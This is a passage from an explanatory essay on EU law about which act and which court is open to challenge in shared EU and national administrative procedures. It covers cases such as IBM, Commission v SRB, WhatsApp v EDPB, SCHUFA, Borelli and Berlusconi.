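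An exception applies to an intermediate act that has binding effects and concludes a special procedure of its own. The parties argued over a 1967 case, *Cimenteries*, in which companies were protected from fines because they had notified an agreement to the Commission. The Commission then ended that protection by telling them the result of its preliminary examination. They could challenge this at once because it left them legally worse off from that day.

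The statement of objections did not change IBM's legal position in that way. It did not order IBM to alter its marketing or expose it to fines from which it had previously been safe. The Commission could still withdraw any of the charges. It could not add new ones to its final decision without first sending IBM a fresh statement, but that restriction protected IBM.

### Reasons for waiting until the end

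The judges' main reason was that an early lawsuit could force them to decide questions on which the Commission had not yet taken a position. They would be doing the Commission's job as well as their own. The Commission might also change or drop the charges after IBM replied.

Early review could also be wasted effort, because a procedural mistake may turn out to make no difference. The CJEU left it to a later court to decide whether any earlier illegality was serious enough to affect the final decision. IBM countered that early review would prevent waste, because an authority that learned of a mistake in time could avoid having its final decision annulled years later.

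The Commission argued that no administrative procedure could work if companies could go to court at every stage. It also argued that the rule helps companies, because if every adverse step were open to challenge, a company would have to contest each one or be bound by it. Companies' later experience with the two-month deadline for bringing a challenge supported this second argument, though the Commission, as the defendant, had an interest in making it.

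### What the rule costs

The person affected has to go through the whole procedure before a court will review it. IBM had to answer the Commission's charges, and the judges treated the burden of defending itself as an ordinary effect of any procedural step. They accepted that the statement of objections might show IBM that it ran a real risk of a fine, but called this "merely a consequence of fact" and not a legal effect.

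That distinction is hard on people with fewer resources than IBM. An open investigation can scare off customers and lead to years of legal fees, and annulling the final decision does not bring back the customers or the money. If the investigation ends without a decision against the company, the company may have nothing to challenge.

Early lawsuits can also harm others. Memorex, a competitor that had complained about IBM, joined the case on the Commission's side. It called the lawsuit a delaying tactic and said the delay was seriously damaging its business. IBM had to pay Memorex's legal costs as well as the Commission's.

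The judges did not need to decide whether a court could step in early in exceptional circumstances, where the acts "lack even the appearance of legality", because IBM's case was not of that kind.

The rule is easiest to defend when one court can review everything at the end. In IBM's case, the Commission carried out every stage, so a challenge to its final decision would have covered them all. Such a challenge is less certain to cover every stage when a national authority carries out one of them. In *Borelli*, for example, the EU court could not review a national opinion.

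### Commission v SRB

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with large failing banks. It can put a bank into resolution, an orderly alternative to ordinary insolvency, for example by selling the bank to a competitor. On 7 June 2017 it adopted a resolution scheme for the Spanish bank Banco Popular, and the Commission endorsed the scheme the same day.

The law sets a very tight timetable for this:

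1. The SRB adopts a scheme and sends it to the Commission immediately.
2. Within 12 hours, the Commission can propose that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, object. The grounds are that resolution is not in the public interest or that the scheme needs a materially different amount from the EU's resolution fund.
3. Within 24 hours, the Commission endorses the scheme or objects to other parts of it that involve discretion.
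4. After an objection, the SRB has eight hours to change the scheme as instructed. If the Council finds that resolution is not in the public interest, the bank instead goes through winding-up under national law.

Two foundations challenged the SRB's scheme, and in 2022 the General Court held that they could. The Commission appealed, arguing in effect that they should have challenged its endorsement of the scheme instead.

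The Court of Justice agreed in June 2024. According to the CJEU's digest of the judgment, the judges looked at the scheme's content, its context and the SRB's powers. The scheme was not binding on anyone when the SRB adopted it, because it could enter into force only with the Commission's endorsement. The Commission and the Council could also replace the SRB's view on the discretionary questions with their own.

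The context was a much older rule about delegation, from *Meroni* (1958). The Court held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to another body, but not a wide discretion to make policy, because that would bring about an "actual transfer of responsibility" to a body that the Treaties had not set up to bear it. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had kept only the power to refuse its approval, which the Court found insufficient.

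Resolving a bank involves policy choices about how to weigh financial stability against the interests of shareholders, creditors and national budgets. If the SRB's scheme had bound people without the Commission's approval, the arrangement would have conflicted with *Meroni*. The judges found that the law avoided this conflict because the Commission, or sometimes the Council, made the final assessment of those choices.

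The General Court had tried to separate the technical parts of the scheme from the discretionary ones, but the Court of Justice thought they were too closely linked. It held that the Commission, not the SRB, must defend the resolution in court.

Courts can still review the SRB's work, because someone who challenges the endorsement can argue that the scheme behind it was unlawful. The Commission also counts as having adopted the scheme's information and reasons, so it cannot defend itself by saying that the SRB wrote them.

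Under the ruling, an institution can be answerable for a draft that it endorsed but barely read, because the judges relied on the Commission's power to object without asking how thoroughly it had examined this scheme. The Commission does have access to information before the 24 hours begin, since its representative can attend the SRB's meetings and see all the documents.

For the two foundations, the ruling came seven years after the event and told them that they had challenged the wrong act.

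The same agency can also take some decisions without approval. In *ABLV Bank AS, en liquidation v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice confirmed that the SRB may decide not to resolve a failing bank. The SRB welcomed the ruling that such decisions need no further endorsement by other EU institutions. That leaves no endorsement to challenge, and the SRB had to defend its own decision in this case. The body that has to answer for a decision can therefore depend on the type of decision, even within one agency.

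### Sberbank and direct concern

Finding the right act is not enough if it is of direct concern only to someone else. Direct concern has two parts:

- The act must directly affect the applicant's legal situation.
- It must leave no discretion to those who implement it, so that its effects follow automatically from EU rules.

The Russian bank Sberbank failed on the first part. It wholly owned an Austrian company, Sberbank Europe, which wholly owned a Croatian bank. The Croatian bank ran short of cash around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 27 February the European Central Bank found that it was failing or likely to fail. Two days later the SRB adopted a scheme to sell it to another bank, and the Commission endorsed the scheme.

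Sberbank challenged the SRB's two valuation reports, its scheme and the Commission's endorsement. The General Court dismissed the whole action. It treated the valuation reports as preparatory acts and held that neither the scheme nor the endorsement directly concerned Sberbank.

On appeal, the CJEU applied *Commission v SRB* to the scheme in *Case C‑791/23 P* (2025). Only the endorsement had binding effects, so Sberbank could not challenge the scheme, whether or not it directly concerned the bank.

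On the remaining step, the endorsement, Sberbank argued that it had lost control of a bank in its group. The judges replied that Sberbank had never had any legal rights in the Croatian bank, such as a right to dividends or to take part in its management. Those rights belonged to the Austrian company. The judges regarded the fall in the value of Sberbank's shares in that company as an economic effect, not a change in Sberbank's legal situation.

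The test depends on legal rights, so it was not enough that Sberbank had suffered a real loss and controlled the Croatian bank in practice. Each intermediate company makes the test harder to meet.

The General Court took a similar approach in June 2024, in a case brought by four associations of judges. They challenged a Council decision that made EU funding for Poland depend on reforms to its courts, arguing that the conditions were incompatible with EU law. According to the CJEU's digest, the General Court held that the conditions determined only whether Poland would receive the money and did not change any judge's legal position. It dismissed the case without deciding whether the conditions were lawful.

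### WhatsApp Ireland v EDPB

In *WhatsApp*, the company affected was able to challenge an intermediate act. The case concerned data protection investigations of companies that operate across the EU. The authority where the company has its European headquarters leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the authorities of the other countries concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the points in dispute. The lead authority then issues the final decision.

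PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs* gives the dates:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| December 2018 | The Irish authority began to investigate how clearly WhatsApp told people what it did with their data. |
| December 2020 | It sent a draft decision to the other authorities. It proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. |
| January 2021 | Eight authorities objected. |
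| 28 July 2021 | The EDPB required the Irish authority to find more infringements and raise the fine. |
| 20 August 2021 | The Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million. |
| 1 November 2021 | WhatsApp challenged the EDPB's decision in the General Court. |
| 7 December 2022 | The General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible. |
| 10 February 2026 | The Court of Justice overturned that ruling. |

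The General Court had followed the *IBM* rule closely. It treated the EDPB's decision as an intermediate act and told WhatsApp to challenge the Irish authority's final decision in an Irish court. The EDPB defended this view, arguing that its own decision bound only the national authorities, that the Irish authority kept some discretion, and that only the Irish authority's final decision was enforceable against WhatsApp (Healy and Hunt, 2026, *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions*).

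The Court of Justice held that the General Court had confused two questions, as Wilson Sonsini's *Court of Justice of the European Union Confirms Judicial Review* (2026) explains. Whether an act can be challenged depends on its legal effects, not on who is suing. The EDPB's decision bound the Irish authority and the other authorities concerned, and it settled every issue the EDPB had to decide. It therefore could not count as a mere intermediate act, according to the CJEU's *GDPR* (2026), a press release on the judgment.

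The judges then found that the decision was of direct concern to WhatsApp because it met both parts of the test. The decision changed WhatsApp's legal position, since the company had to alter its contracts with users, among other things. It also left the Irish authority no discretion on the points the EDPB had settled.

One of those points was "lossy hashed data", codes that WhatsApp computed from the contact details of people who did not use the service. The Irish draft had not treated these codes as personal data. The EDPB decided that they were personal data, and the Irish authority had to adopt that finding even if it disagreed.

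The Irish authority still set the exact fines and decided the matters to which nobody had objected, but its discretion over those parts of the decision did not make the EDPB's rulings on other parts any less binding. *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions* (Pingen, 2026) notes that it also did not matter that nobody could enforce the EDPB's decision directly against WhatsApp.

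*WhatsApp* and *Commission v SRB* differ in what the later body was free to do. Without that distinction they seem hard to reconcile, because in both cases one body settled much of the content and another then gave the decision its final form.

| Case | Act challenged | Could an authority still change it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *IBM* | The Commission's statement of objections | Yes, the Commission could withdraw charges | Not challengeable |
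| *Commission v SRB* | The SRB's resolution scheme | Yes, the Commission or the Council could object | Not challengeable |
| *Sberbank* | The Commission's endorsement | No | Binding, but not of direct concern to Sberbank |
| *WhatsApp* | The EDPB's decision | No, not on the points it settled | Challengeable by WhatsApp |

The order of the acts is therefore only a rough guide to which one counts as the decision. In *Commission v SRB*, the last act was the one to challenge because the Commission could have refused. In *WhatsApp*, the Irish authority acted last but could not change the EDPB's findings.

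Wilson Sonsini expects the ruling to apply to all procedures that EU bodies and national authorities share. This seems right for binding intermediate decisions, but it is less clear for other acts. Healy and Hunt suggest that companies may now also be able to challenge the EDPB's opinions under Article 64 of the GDPR, although they describe those opinions as non-binding. If the opinions are non-binding, this suggestion goes further than the judgment, which relies on binding effect. Peter Craddock, a data protection lawyer quoted by PPC Land, also concludes that companies may be able to challenge the opinions, but he argues that the opinions do bind national authorities.

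### Two lawsuits over one fine

WhatsApp is now contesting the same fine in two cases, one in the General Court against the EDPB's decision and one in the Irish courts against the Irish authority's final decision. In earlier cases such as *Berlusconi*, the Court of Justice tended to have one court review the whole of a shared procedure. In WhatsApp's case, it treated the two decisions as separate acts with separate legal effects, as MediaLaws' *Judicial Review in Diagonal Composite Procedures after Case C-97/23* explains.

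Only the EU courts can annul the EDPB's decision, and only the Irish courts can review what the Irish authority decided for itself, such as the exact fines. If an Irish court's ruling depends on whether the EDPB's decision is valid, it must pause the case or refer the question to the Court of Justice.

This makes review more complete, but also slower and more expensive. The Court of Justice ruled more than seven years after the investigation began, and by then no EU court had considered whether the EDPB was right about WhatsApp. The Court sent the case back to the General Court to decide that. PPC Land reports a concern that companies could use direct challenges to prolong the disputes the EDPB exists to settle. But Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University told Courthouse News that the ruling makes the enforcement system more defensible, because EU judges can test the EDPB's binding decisions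 directly.

Other companies had been waiting for the ruling. Wilson Sonsini counts seven similar actions. Healy and Hunt describe four of them, all brought by Meta or WhatsApp, including one over a decision that led to a €1.2 billion fine. The case numbers show that the companies filed all four after the General Court had dismissed WhatsApp's first action as inadmissible in December 2022.

### The two-month deadline

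Someone who could have challenged an EU act directly but missed the two-month deadline may be unable to dispute its validity later in a national court. This rule comes from a case about a German company, TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf.

Suppose a company receives a fine based on an EDPB decision and sues only in its national court. Six months later, it argues there that the EDPB misread the GDPR. The national court cannot annul the EDPB's decision. It could normally ask the Court of Justice whether the decision is valid, but under *TWD* the company may have lost the right to raise the point. The national court would then have to accept the EDPB's findings, and the company could dispute only what the national authority itself decided.

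Taylor Wessing's *GDPR disputes* (2025) therefore described a direct action as often necessary, almost a year before the Court of Justice confirmed that companies could bring one. Ćapeta also raised the *TWD* problem in her opinion, according to MediaLaws.

A company that did not challenge an EDPB decision before February 2026 could argue that it had no clear right to do so, because the General Court had held such actions inadmissible. That argument is much weaker now that WhatsApp has won the right to challenge an EDPB decision early, so waiting is riskier for other companies. This is a milder version of what the Commission warned about in 1981, because companies only have to challenge intermediate acts that bind them in this way, not every procedural step.

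The start date of the two-month limit for suing can also decide a case. The EDPB argued that the limit ran from 13 August 2021, when WhatsApp learned of the decision, which would have made its action of 1 November too late. The Court of Justice counted from 2 September, when the EDPB published the decision on its website. PPC Land reports that this gave WhatsApp until 2 November, the day after it sued.

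A company as large as WhatsApp can pay lawyers to watch for such dates, but a smaller one might easily assume that it should wait for the final decision and challenge that, as it usually can under *IBM*.

### SCHUFA and the credit score

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her.

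She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR. That article protects people from decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

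The judges' reasoning in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) follows the three conditions in the article:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. **It must be based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

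The score was therefore itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though SCHUFA never lent anyone money.

The judges supported this reading by considering what would happen if the score were only a preparatory act. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ that information, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The judges called this a gap ("lacuna") in legal protection.

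Credit scoring can still be legal after the ruling, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because the law regulated how companies use scores and not how they produce them.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) welcomes the ruling but points out that the same score could count as a decision at a bank that rejects everyone below a cutoff and not at one that treats it as one factor among many. This is a practical problem because the scoring company must give people some of the required information before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. The judges also did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws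 strongly" on it. Following it in "almost all cases" was enough, but a bank that did so 70% of the time would be harder to classify.

Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit score as a decision, whatever the lender does with it. It cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to disclose people's scores and the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone later uses the scores. This approach would be easier to apply, but it would also cover scores that had little influence on anyone.

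*SCHUFA* interprets Article 22 as it stood in December 2023. PPC Land reports that the Commission proposed major amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so anyone relying on the ruling should check the current text.

### Formal authority and practical influence

In *Commission v SRB*, the SRB had the most practical influence. It wrote the scheme, and the Commission agreed to it the same day. But the judges held the Commission answerable because it had the legal power to bring the scheme into force. In *SCHUFA*, the bank had the legal power to grant or refuse the loan, but the judges treated the credit score as the decision because it usually determined the bank's answer.

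Each case would have had the opposite result under the other's test. A credit score does not bind a bank, so it would be a preparatory act under the test from *Commission v SRB*. The SRB's scheme would have been a decision under the test from *SCHUFA*, because the Commission "drew strongly" on it.

The rulings are consistent because they answer different legal questions. Article 263 TFEU determines which acts of EU bodies a court can annul, and so which body has to defend them. Article 22 GDPR determines when people have special protection against automated processing, including by private companies. It expressly covers significant effects that are not legal effects. Such effects are not enough under Article 263, so IBM's risk of a fine and Sberbank's falling share value did not count.

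*SCHUFA* therefore does not prove that people can now challenge any influential draft in the EU courts, and *Commission v SRB* does not support a scoring company's claim that only its customer decides.

In all these cases, the judges were concerned with whether the person affected could still challenge the earlier step or have it explained. Calling a step preparatory does less harm when someone later in the process can answer for it. IBM could raise defects in the statement of objections later, and the foundations could have attacked the SRB's scheme by challenging the Commission's endorsement, but OQ could not get an explanation of the score from the bank.

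But this concern does not override the conditions in Article 263. The associations of judges argued that the General Court should relax the test of direct concern because of systemic failings in the Polish judicial system. The court held that even such failings could not justify an exception.

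## Which court reviews a shared EU procedure, and what no court reviews

A person who knows which act to challenge still has to find a court that can review it. In the EU, national courts review the acts of national authorities, and the EU courts review the acts of EU bodies. This is simple when one authority makes the whole decision, but in a composite procedure each court may have power over only one stage, and some mistakes are never reviewed.

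### Two sets of courts

Under *Foto-Frost* (1987), a national court that doubts the validity of an EU act can't annul it and must make a preliminary reference to the Court of Justice. Mariolina Eliantonio (2023), in *Access to Justice in Composite Procedures for the Implementation of EU Law*, notes that national courts can even ask about non-binding EU acts. So when an EU body takes the first step and a national authority takes the last, one lawsuit in a national court can usually cover both.

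Nothing similar exists in the other direction. If the General Court doubts whether an Italian region followed Italian law, it can't refer the question to an Italian court. Most of the problems therefore arise in procedures that start with a national authority and end with an EU decision.

Filipe Brito Bastos (2020), in *An Administrative Crack in the EU's Rule of Law*, distinguishes four roles that a national authority can have in these procedures:

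| Role | Example | What the EU side can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopting a binding act | Approving an application to protect a regional food name | The Commission has to register the name. |
| Adopting a provisional act | Suspending sales of a food that may be unsafe | The Commission can confirm, change or reject the suspension. |
| Proposing a draft | Reporting on the risks of a detergent | The Commission can reach the opposite conclusion. |
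| Forwarding documents | Passing on an application to sell genetically modified food | EU bodies assess the application and decide. |

Neither a national authority nor an EU one can make these decisions alone, but the division between the courts treats each decision as if it belonged to one or the other. When the Commission registers a food name, for example, the national authority has settled the content, but only the Commission can protect the name across the EU.

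The Court of Justice has dealt with this by looking at which authority had the real choice. Brito Bastos calls that authority's position "decisional dominance", meaning the discretion to fix the content of the final decision. EU authorities are dominant in almost all composite procedures, and binding national acts are extremely rare. The Court does not use the term, but the idea explains why its two main judgments, *Borelli* and *Berlusconi*, reached different results.

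### Borelli and the binding opinion

In 1988 an Italian company, Oleificio Borelli, applied for EU agricultural funding to build an oil mill in Liguria. The Commission made the final decision but could fund a project only if the regional authority gave a favourable opinion. Vanhamme (1994), in *Case C-97/91, Oleificio Borelli Spa v. Commission of the European Communities*, recounts that Liguria supported the application at first, but the Commission gave priority to other projects. When the application came up again in 1990, Liguria gave a negative opinion, so the Commission had to refuse.

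Borelli believed that Liguria had misjudged the company's contracts with olive growers. But Italian courts would not review the region's opinion, because Italian law treated it as a preparatory step. Borelli therefore went to the Court of Justice and argued that the Commission's refusal was flawed because it relied on the region's mistake.

The Court ruled against Borelli in December 1992. It had no power to review an act of a regional authority, and it held that a mistake in the opinion could not invalidate the Commission's refusal. But it held that national courts must let people challenge a binding opinion of this kind on the same terms as any final measure of the same authority, even if national procedural rules don't allow it.

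Some scholars accused the Court of denying Borelli justice, since the company lost and would have had to start again in Italy. An Advocate General in a later case accepted that the solution was "harsh". Brito Bastos defends it in an earlier article, *The Borelli Doctrine Revisited* (2015), arguing that the Court had to respect the limits of its own powers and still make sure that some court could review the opinion. This is a good defence of the rule for later applicants, who know where to sue, but a weaker one for Borelli, which had gone to the EU court because Italian law seemed to offer it no other way to challenge the opinion.

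*Borelli* left open what happens if the EU authority decides before the national court has finished. The Court answered part of this in *Jeanningros* (January 2020). The national case must continue, and if the national court finds the preparatory act invalid, the EU authority should revoke the decision it based on that act. Eliantonio points out that applicants still don't know what to do if the Commission refuses to revoke its decision, or if nobody tells it about the national ruling.

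### Berlusconi and the non-binding proposal

From the 1990s, Silvio Berlusconi's company Fininvest held about 30% of Mediolanum, which controlled the bank Banca Mediolanum. After Berlusconi was convicted of tax fraud, Italian regulators found that he no longer met the legal standard of good reputation and ordered Fininvest to sell most of its stake. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, annulled that order in March 2016 because the regulators had applied new rules to a stake that predated them.

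Meanwhile, Banca Mediolanum had taken over its parent company, so Fininvest now owned shares in the bank itself. The Bank of Italy and the European Central Bank (ECB) decided that this required fresh approval. The Bank of Italy sent the ECB a proposal to oppose the acquisition, and the ECB opposed it in October 2016.

Berlusconi and Fininvest challenged the ECB's decision in the General Court. They also went back to the Council of State, arguing that the Bank of Italy's proposal was void because it disregarded the March judgment. The Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether national courts could review the proposal.

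The Court held in December 2018 that they could not. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Silvio Berlusconi and Another v Banca d'Italia and Others* (2018), a press release on the judgment, gives three main reasons:

1. **The ECB alone had the power to decide.** The Bank of Italy's proposal did not bind it, and Article 263 TFEU gives the EU courts exclusive power to review the acts of EU institutions.
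2. **Two reviews could produce conflicting answers.** An Italian court might find the proposal unlawful while the EU courts upheld a decision based on the same analysis.
3. **National courts have a duty to cooperate.** EU countries and institutions must help each other carry out EU law, which here meant that national courts had to leave the review to the EU courts.

The EU courts therefore had to review both the ECB's decision and any defects in the proposal that could affect it. It made no difference that Berlusconi was asking the Council of State to enforce its own final judgment.

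Before the ruling, the Advocate General compared the proposal to the preparatory steps in *IBM*, which a company can't challenge before the final decision. Wilbrandt-Gotowicz (2023) similarly argues in *Judicial Control in Integrated Composite Administrative Proceedings* that a lawsuit against a non-binding proposal may be premature, because the EU authority can still reject the proposal. Having too many remedies can therefore be a problem, as well as having too few.

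The two judgments lead to opposite results:

| | *Borelli* | *Berlusconi* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National step | An opinion that bound the Commission | A proposal that the ECB could reject |
| Dominant authority | The region | The ECB |
| Courts that review the national step | National courts | EU courts, as part of a challenge to the final decision |
| Can a defect in the national step make the EU decision invalid? | No, though a national ruling can require the EU authority to revoke it | Yes, if it is serious enough |

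Berlusconi eventually won in September 2024, when the Court of Justice annulled the ECB's decision. It did so because he had only kept a stake he had acquired before the relevant EU rules became part of national law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prudential supervision of credit institutions* (2024). The Council of State had given a similar reason in 2016. Berlusconi still had a remedy with only one set of courts, but it took almost eight years to get the decision annulled.

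### When an early mistake invalidates the final decision

A final decision is derivatively illegal when an unlawful earlier step makes it unlawful. Under *Borelli* and *Berlusconi*, whether this can happen usually depends on which authority had the real power to decide, known as decisional dominance. An EU authority that was free to reject a national proposal shares responsibility for the proposal's mistakes, because it could have checked the proposal before endorsing it. An authority that had to follow a binding opinion could not have rejected it.

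Many of the examples concern the right to be heard. *Composite Procedures, the Violation of Fundamental Rights* (2024) describes *Mediocurso*, in which a national authority had given a recipient of EU funds too little time to comment. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's final decision, although the national authority had made the mistake. The EU authority itself can sometimes prevent this by hearing the person before it decides.

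The case law is not entirely consistent about who must hear the person affected. In some cases a proper hearing at the national stage was enough, but in a series of cases on the repayment of import duties, the Court required a hearing before the Commission, which had the discretion to decide. The second approach is safer for the person affected, because they can speak directly to the authority that can change the outcome.

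An EU authority can also rely on a national authority's reasons instead of writing its own, as long as those reasons are clear and the person has been able to read them. But if particular facts were decisive, the EU authority should include them in its own decision.

The EU courts examine only those early defects that "would be such as to affect the validity of that final decision", according to the judgment as quoted in Leiden Law Blog's *Berlusconi v Bank of Italy*. A missing signature on a covering letter would probably not be enough.

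In some procedures, nobody can tell at the start which authority will be dominant. *Association Greenpeace France* (2000) concerned the approval of genetically modified products. A national authority assessed an application first, and a favourable assessment then went to the other countries. If none of them objected, the first authority gave its consent. If one objected and the countries could not agree, the Commission decided.

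The Court held that people could challenge the first authority's assessment in a national court. It also accepted that a defect in the assessment could, under certain conditions, invalidate a later Commission decision. Brito Bastos thinks this combination makes sense because the first authority could not know whether its view would settle the matter.

### The breach of national law that nobody can review

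EU legislation often regulates only parts of the national stage. National law covers the rest and may set a quorum for a committee, exclude officials with a conflict of interest, or require an authority to consult certain people. Brito Bastos argues that in most composite procedures, no court can review a breach of these national rules.

His example is a fish farm in Portuguese waters that wants to raise a non-native species. If the farm could affect the environment in other countries, the procedure works like this:

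1. The Portuguese Ministry of the Sea assesses the application.
2. If it is in favour, it sends a non-binding draft decision to the Commission.
3. The Commission makes the final decision.

Portuguese law gives municipalities a right to be heard in such procedures, so that they can defend public interests like health and the environment. The EU regulation on these fish farms has no such rule. Suppose the ministry fails to hear a coastal municipality, and the Commission approves the farm.

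The municipality can't challenge the draft in a Portuguese court because the draft doesn't bind the Commission, and under *Berlusconi* only the EU courts can review a draft that isn't binding. It could try to challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, but they don't apply Portuguese administrative law. As a result, no court can act on the ministry's breach of the law.

### Why EU courts don't apply national law

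Brito Bastos gives three reasons why the EU courts can't solve this problem by reviewing the breach themselves.

- **Jurisdiction:** the Treaties give the EU courts the task of applying EU law. In their proceedings, national law is generally a fact to prove and not a set of rules to enforce.
- **Uniformity:** EU law should apply in the same way everywhere. If Portuguese rules could invalidate the Commission's approval, an identical approval could be invalid for a farm in Portugal and valid in a country where municipalities have no right to be heard.
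- **Autonomy:** only EU law can determine whether an EU act is valid. Brito Bastos compares a national breach to a Trojan horse, because it would bring national law into the review of an EU decision.

In 2000, the legal scholar Giorgio Gaja took the opposite view, arguing that the Court of Justice should be able to examine every question relevant to the validity of an EU act, including questions of national law. *Foto-Frost* stops national courts from annulling EU acts, because different national courts might reach different conclusions. Gaja did not think this risk was a reason to stop the Court of Justice from examining national law, since a single court would still have the final word on the EU act.

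The Court has also expanded its powers before. It reviewed acts of the European Parliament in *Les Verts* (1986), although the Treaties did not mention such review. Brito Bastos accepts that this weakens the jurisdiction argument, but thinks uniformity and autonomy still rule out Gaja's solution.

The uniformity argument seems weaker than Brito Bastos suggests. EU lawmakers chose to leave parts of these procedures to national law, so applicants in different countries already face different rules. *Jeanningros* also shows that a national court can indirectly undo an EU decision when the national step was binding, including for a breach of national law. Brito Bastos could reply that in those cases the national authority had fixed the content of the decision, and that no EU court had to apply national law.

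The autonomy objection is harder for Gaja to answer. When a national court annuls a ministry's act, it leaves the EU authority to revoke its own decision. If an EU court annulled the fish farm's approval because of the Portuguese rule, it would make the validity of an EU act depend on national law.

### Three possible exceptions

Brito Bastos allows for three situations in which the EU courts might still deal with a breach of national rules.

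The first is banking supervision, where the ECB has to apply national laws that put EU directives into effect, so the EU courts may have to interpret those laws when they review its decisions. It is doubtful whether this covers a country's general rules on administrative procedure, and Brito Bastos knows of no equivalent arrangement outside banking.

The EU courts can also act when national and EU law protect the same right, such as the right to be heard. They then apply the EU version, so a more generous national rule gives no extra protection. This would probably not help the Portuguese municipality, which has a right under national law to be heard even if the fish farm doesn't affect its own legal position.

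Finally, the EU courts might intervene if the wrong national body had plainly taken the preparatory step. Organisations on EU lists of suspected terrorist groups have argued that the national authority behind their listing had no power to act. The General Court examined British law and found that the Home Secretary was a competent authority. It could presumably also find that an authority was not competent, though probably only in extreme cases.

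### The Corneli case

A case has since tested the banking exception. On 1 January 2019 the ECB put an Italian bank, Banca Carige, under temporary administration. Francesca Corneli, a small shareholder, challenged the decision.

The General Court of the European Union (2022) annulled the ECB's decision. A&O Shearman's *EU General Court clarifies position on right to bring legal proceedings* (2022) explains that the ECB had misapplied the Italian law meant to implement an EU directive. The ECB could not rely on the directive's wording where the Italian law clearly contradicted it. An EU court had annulled an EU decision because of a mistake about national law, an outcome Brito Bastos had considered only a possibility.

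The ECB and the Commission appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025). The Court agreed that Corneli could sue, because the ECB's decision had affected shareholders' rights to elect the people who ran the bank. But it rejected her argument that the ECB had used the wrong legal basis in Italian law, and it sent the case back to the General Court, according to Bion in *EU Court of Justice refers a case concerning ECB's takeover*.

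*Corneli* therefore does little to close the gap. Even the General Court's ruling covered only the ECB's own use of a national banking law connected to a directive. The Portuguese municipality is complaining about how a national ministry followed a general rule of national law, and nothing in *Corneli* lets an EU court review that.

### Problems with the test of discretion

Other gaps affect breaches of EU law too. Eliantonio argues that the test in *Borelli* and *Berlusconi* treats discretion as something an authority either has or lacks, when it comes in several forms. An authority may be free to decide whether to act but not what to decide, or free to assess the facts but not to make policy. Someone who misjudges an authority's discretion could sue in the wrong court and find out after the deadline for suing in the right one.

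The test is also hard to apply to procedures with more than two steps. After *Greenpeace France*, people can challenge the first authority's assessment in its own national courts, but it is unclear which court reviews an objection from another country. Brito Bastos thinks such an objection needs no separate review, because it only moves the decision to the Commission and doesn't determine the result. But a careless objection could still delay an applicant's product by months.

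The problem gets worse when a procedure involves only national authorities. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), one country refused a visa because another objected. The Court of Justice held that the refusing country's courts could review the refusal, but not whether the objection was justified. The applicant had to challenge the objection in the objecting country's courts.

The Court had allowed more review in *Berlioz* (2017), which concerned a request for tax information from another country. It let the courts of the country that received the request review that request for breaches of EU law. Eliantonio suspects the cases differ because the objecting country in the visa case had wide discretion, while the country answering the tax request had little.

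If so, discretion leads to a single review in the EU courts when national and EU authorities share a procedure, but sends people to two sets of courts when only national authorities share it. Eliantonio finds this logical, because countries are equals and their courts don't normally judge one another's authorities. But someone refused a visa may have to sue in a country they have never visited, and Wilbrandt-Gotowicz notes that the Treaties provide no way for courts in different countries to refer questions to one another.

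### Joint work and shared databases

All of these rules assume that a court can tell who did what, which is difficult when national and EU officials work side by side. For example, inspectors from the ECB and a national authority may search a bank together and write one report. A national court that wants to review the search has two bad options. It can refer a question about the EU inspectors to the Court of Justice, which may reject it if nobody can identify their part in the search. Or it can review the whole search itself and risk judging an EU act that only the Court of Justice can declare invalid.

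Some bodies are not clearly EU or national. For example, a coordination group of representatives from each EU country tries to settle disagreements over the approval of medicines. Eliantonio argues that it is neither an EU body whose acts people can challenge under Article 263 nor a national authority. No court clearly has the power to review what it does.

Shared databases create another difficulty. The Schengen Information System lets police and border guards in one country enter an alert that authorities in another can act on, so one country may turn a person away because of a mistaken alert that another entered. An EU agency runs the system but doesn't write the alerts.

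The Court of Justice has clarified part of this for RAPEX, an EU warning system for dangerous products. According to *Composite Procedures, the Violation of Fundamental Rights*, the court indicated in *Funke* that people must be able to challenge a warning in the country that issued it. A manufacturer based elsewhere can therefore contest the warning in that country's courts. If another country then bans the product, it is still unclear whether the manufacturer must also sue there.

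### Proposed repairs

A "reverse" preliminary reference would let the EU courts put questions to national courts. In the fish-farm case, the General Court could ask a Portuguese court whether the ministry had broken Portuguese law. This would spare EU judges from interpreting unfamiliar rules and avoid two separate lawsuits.

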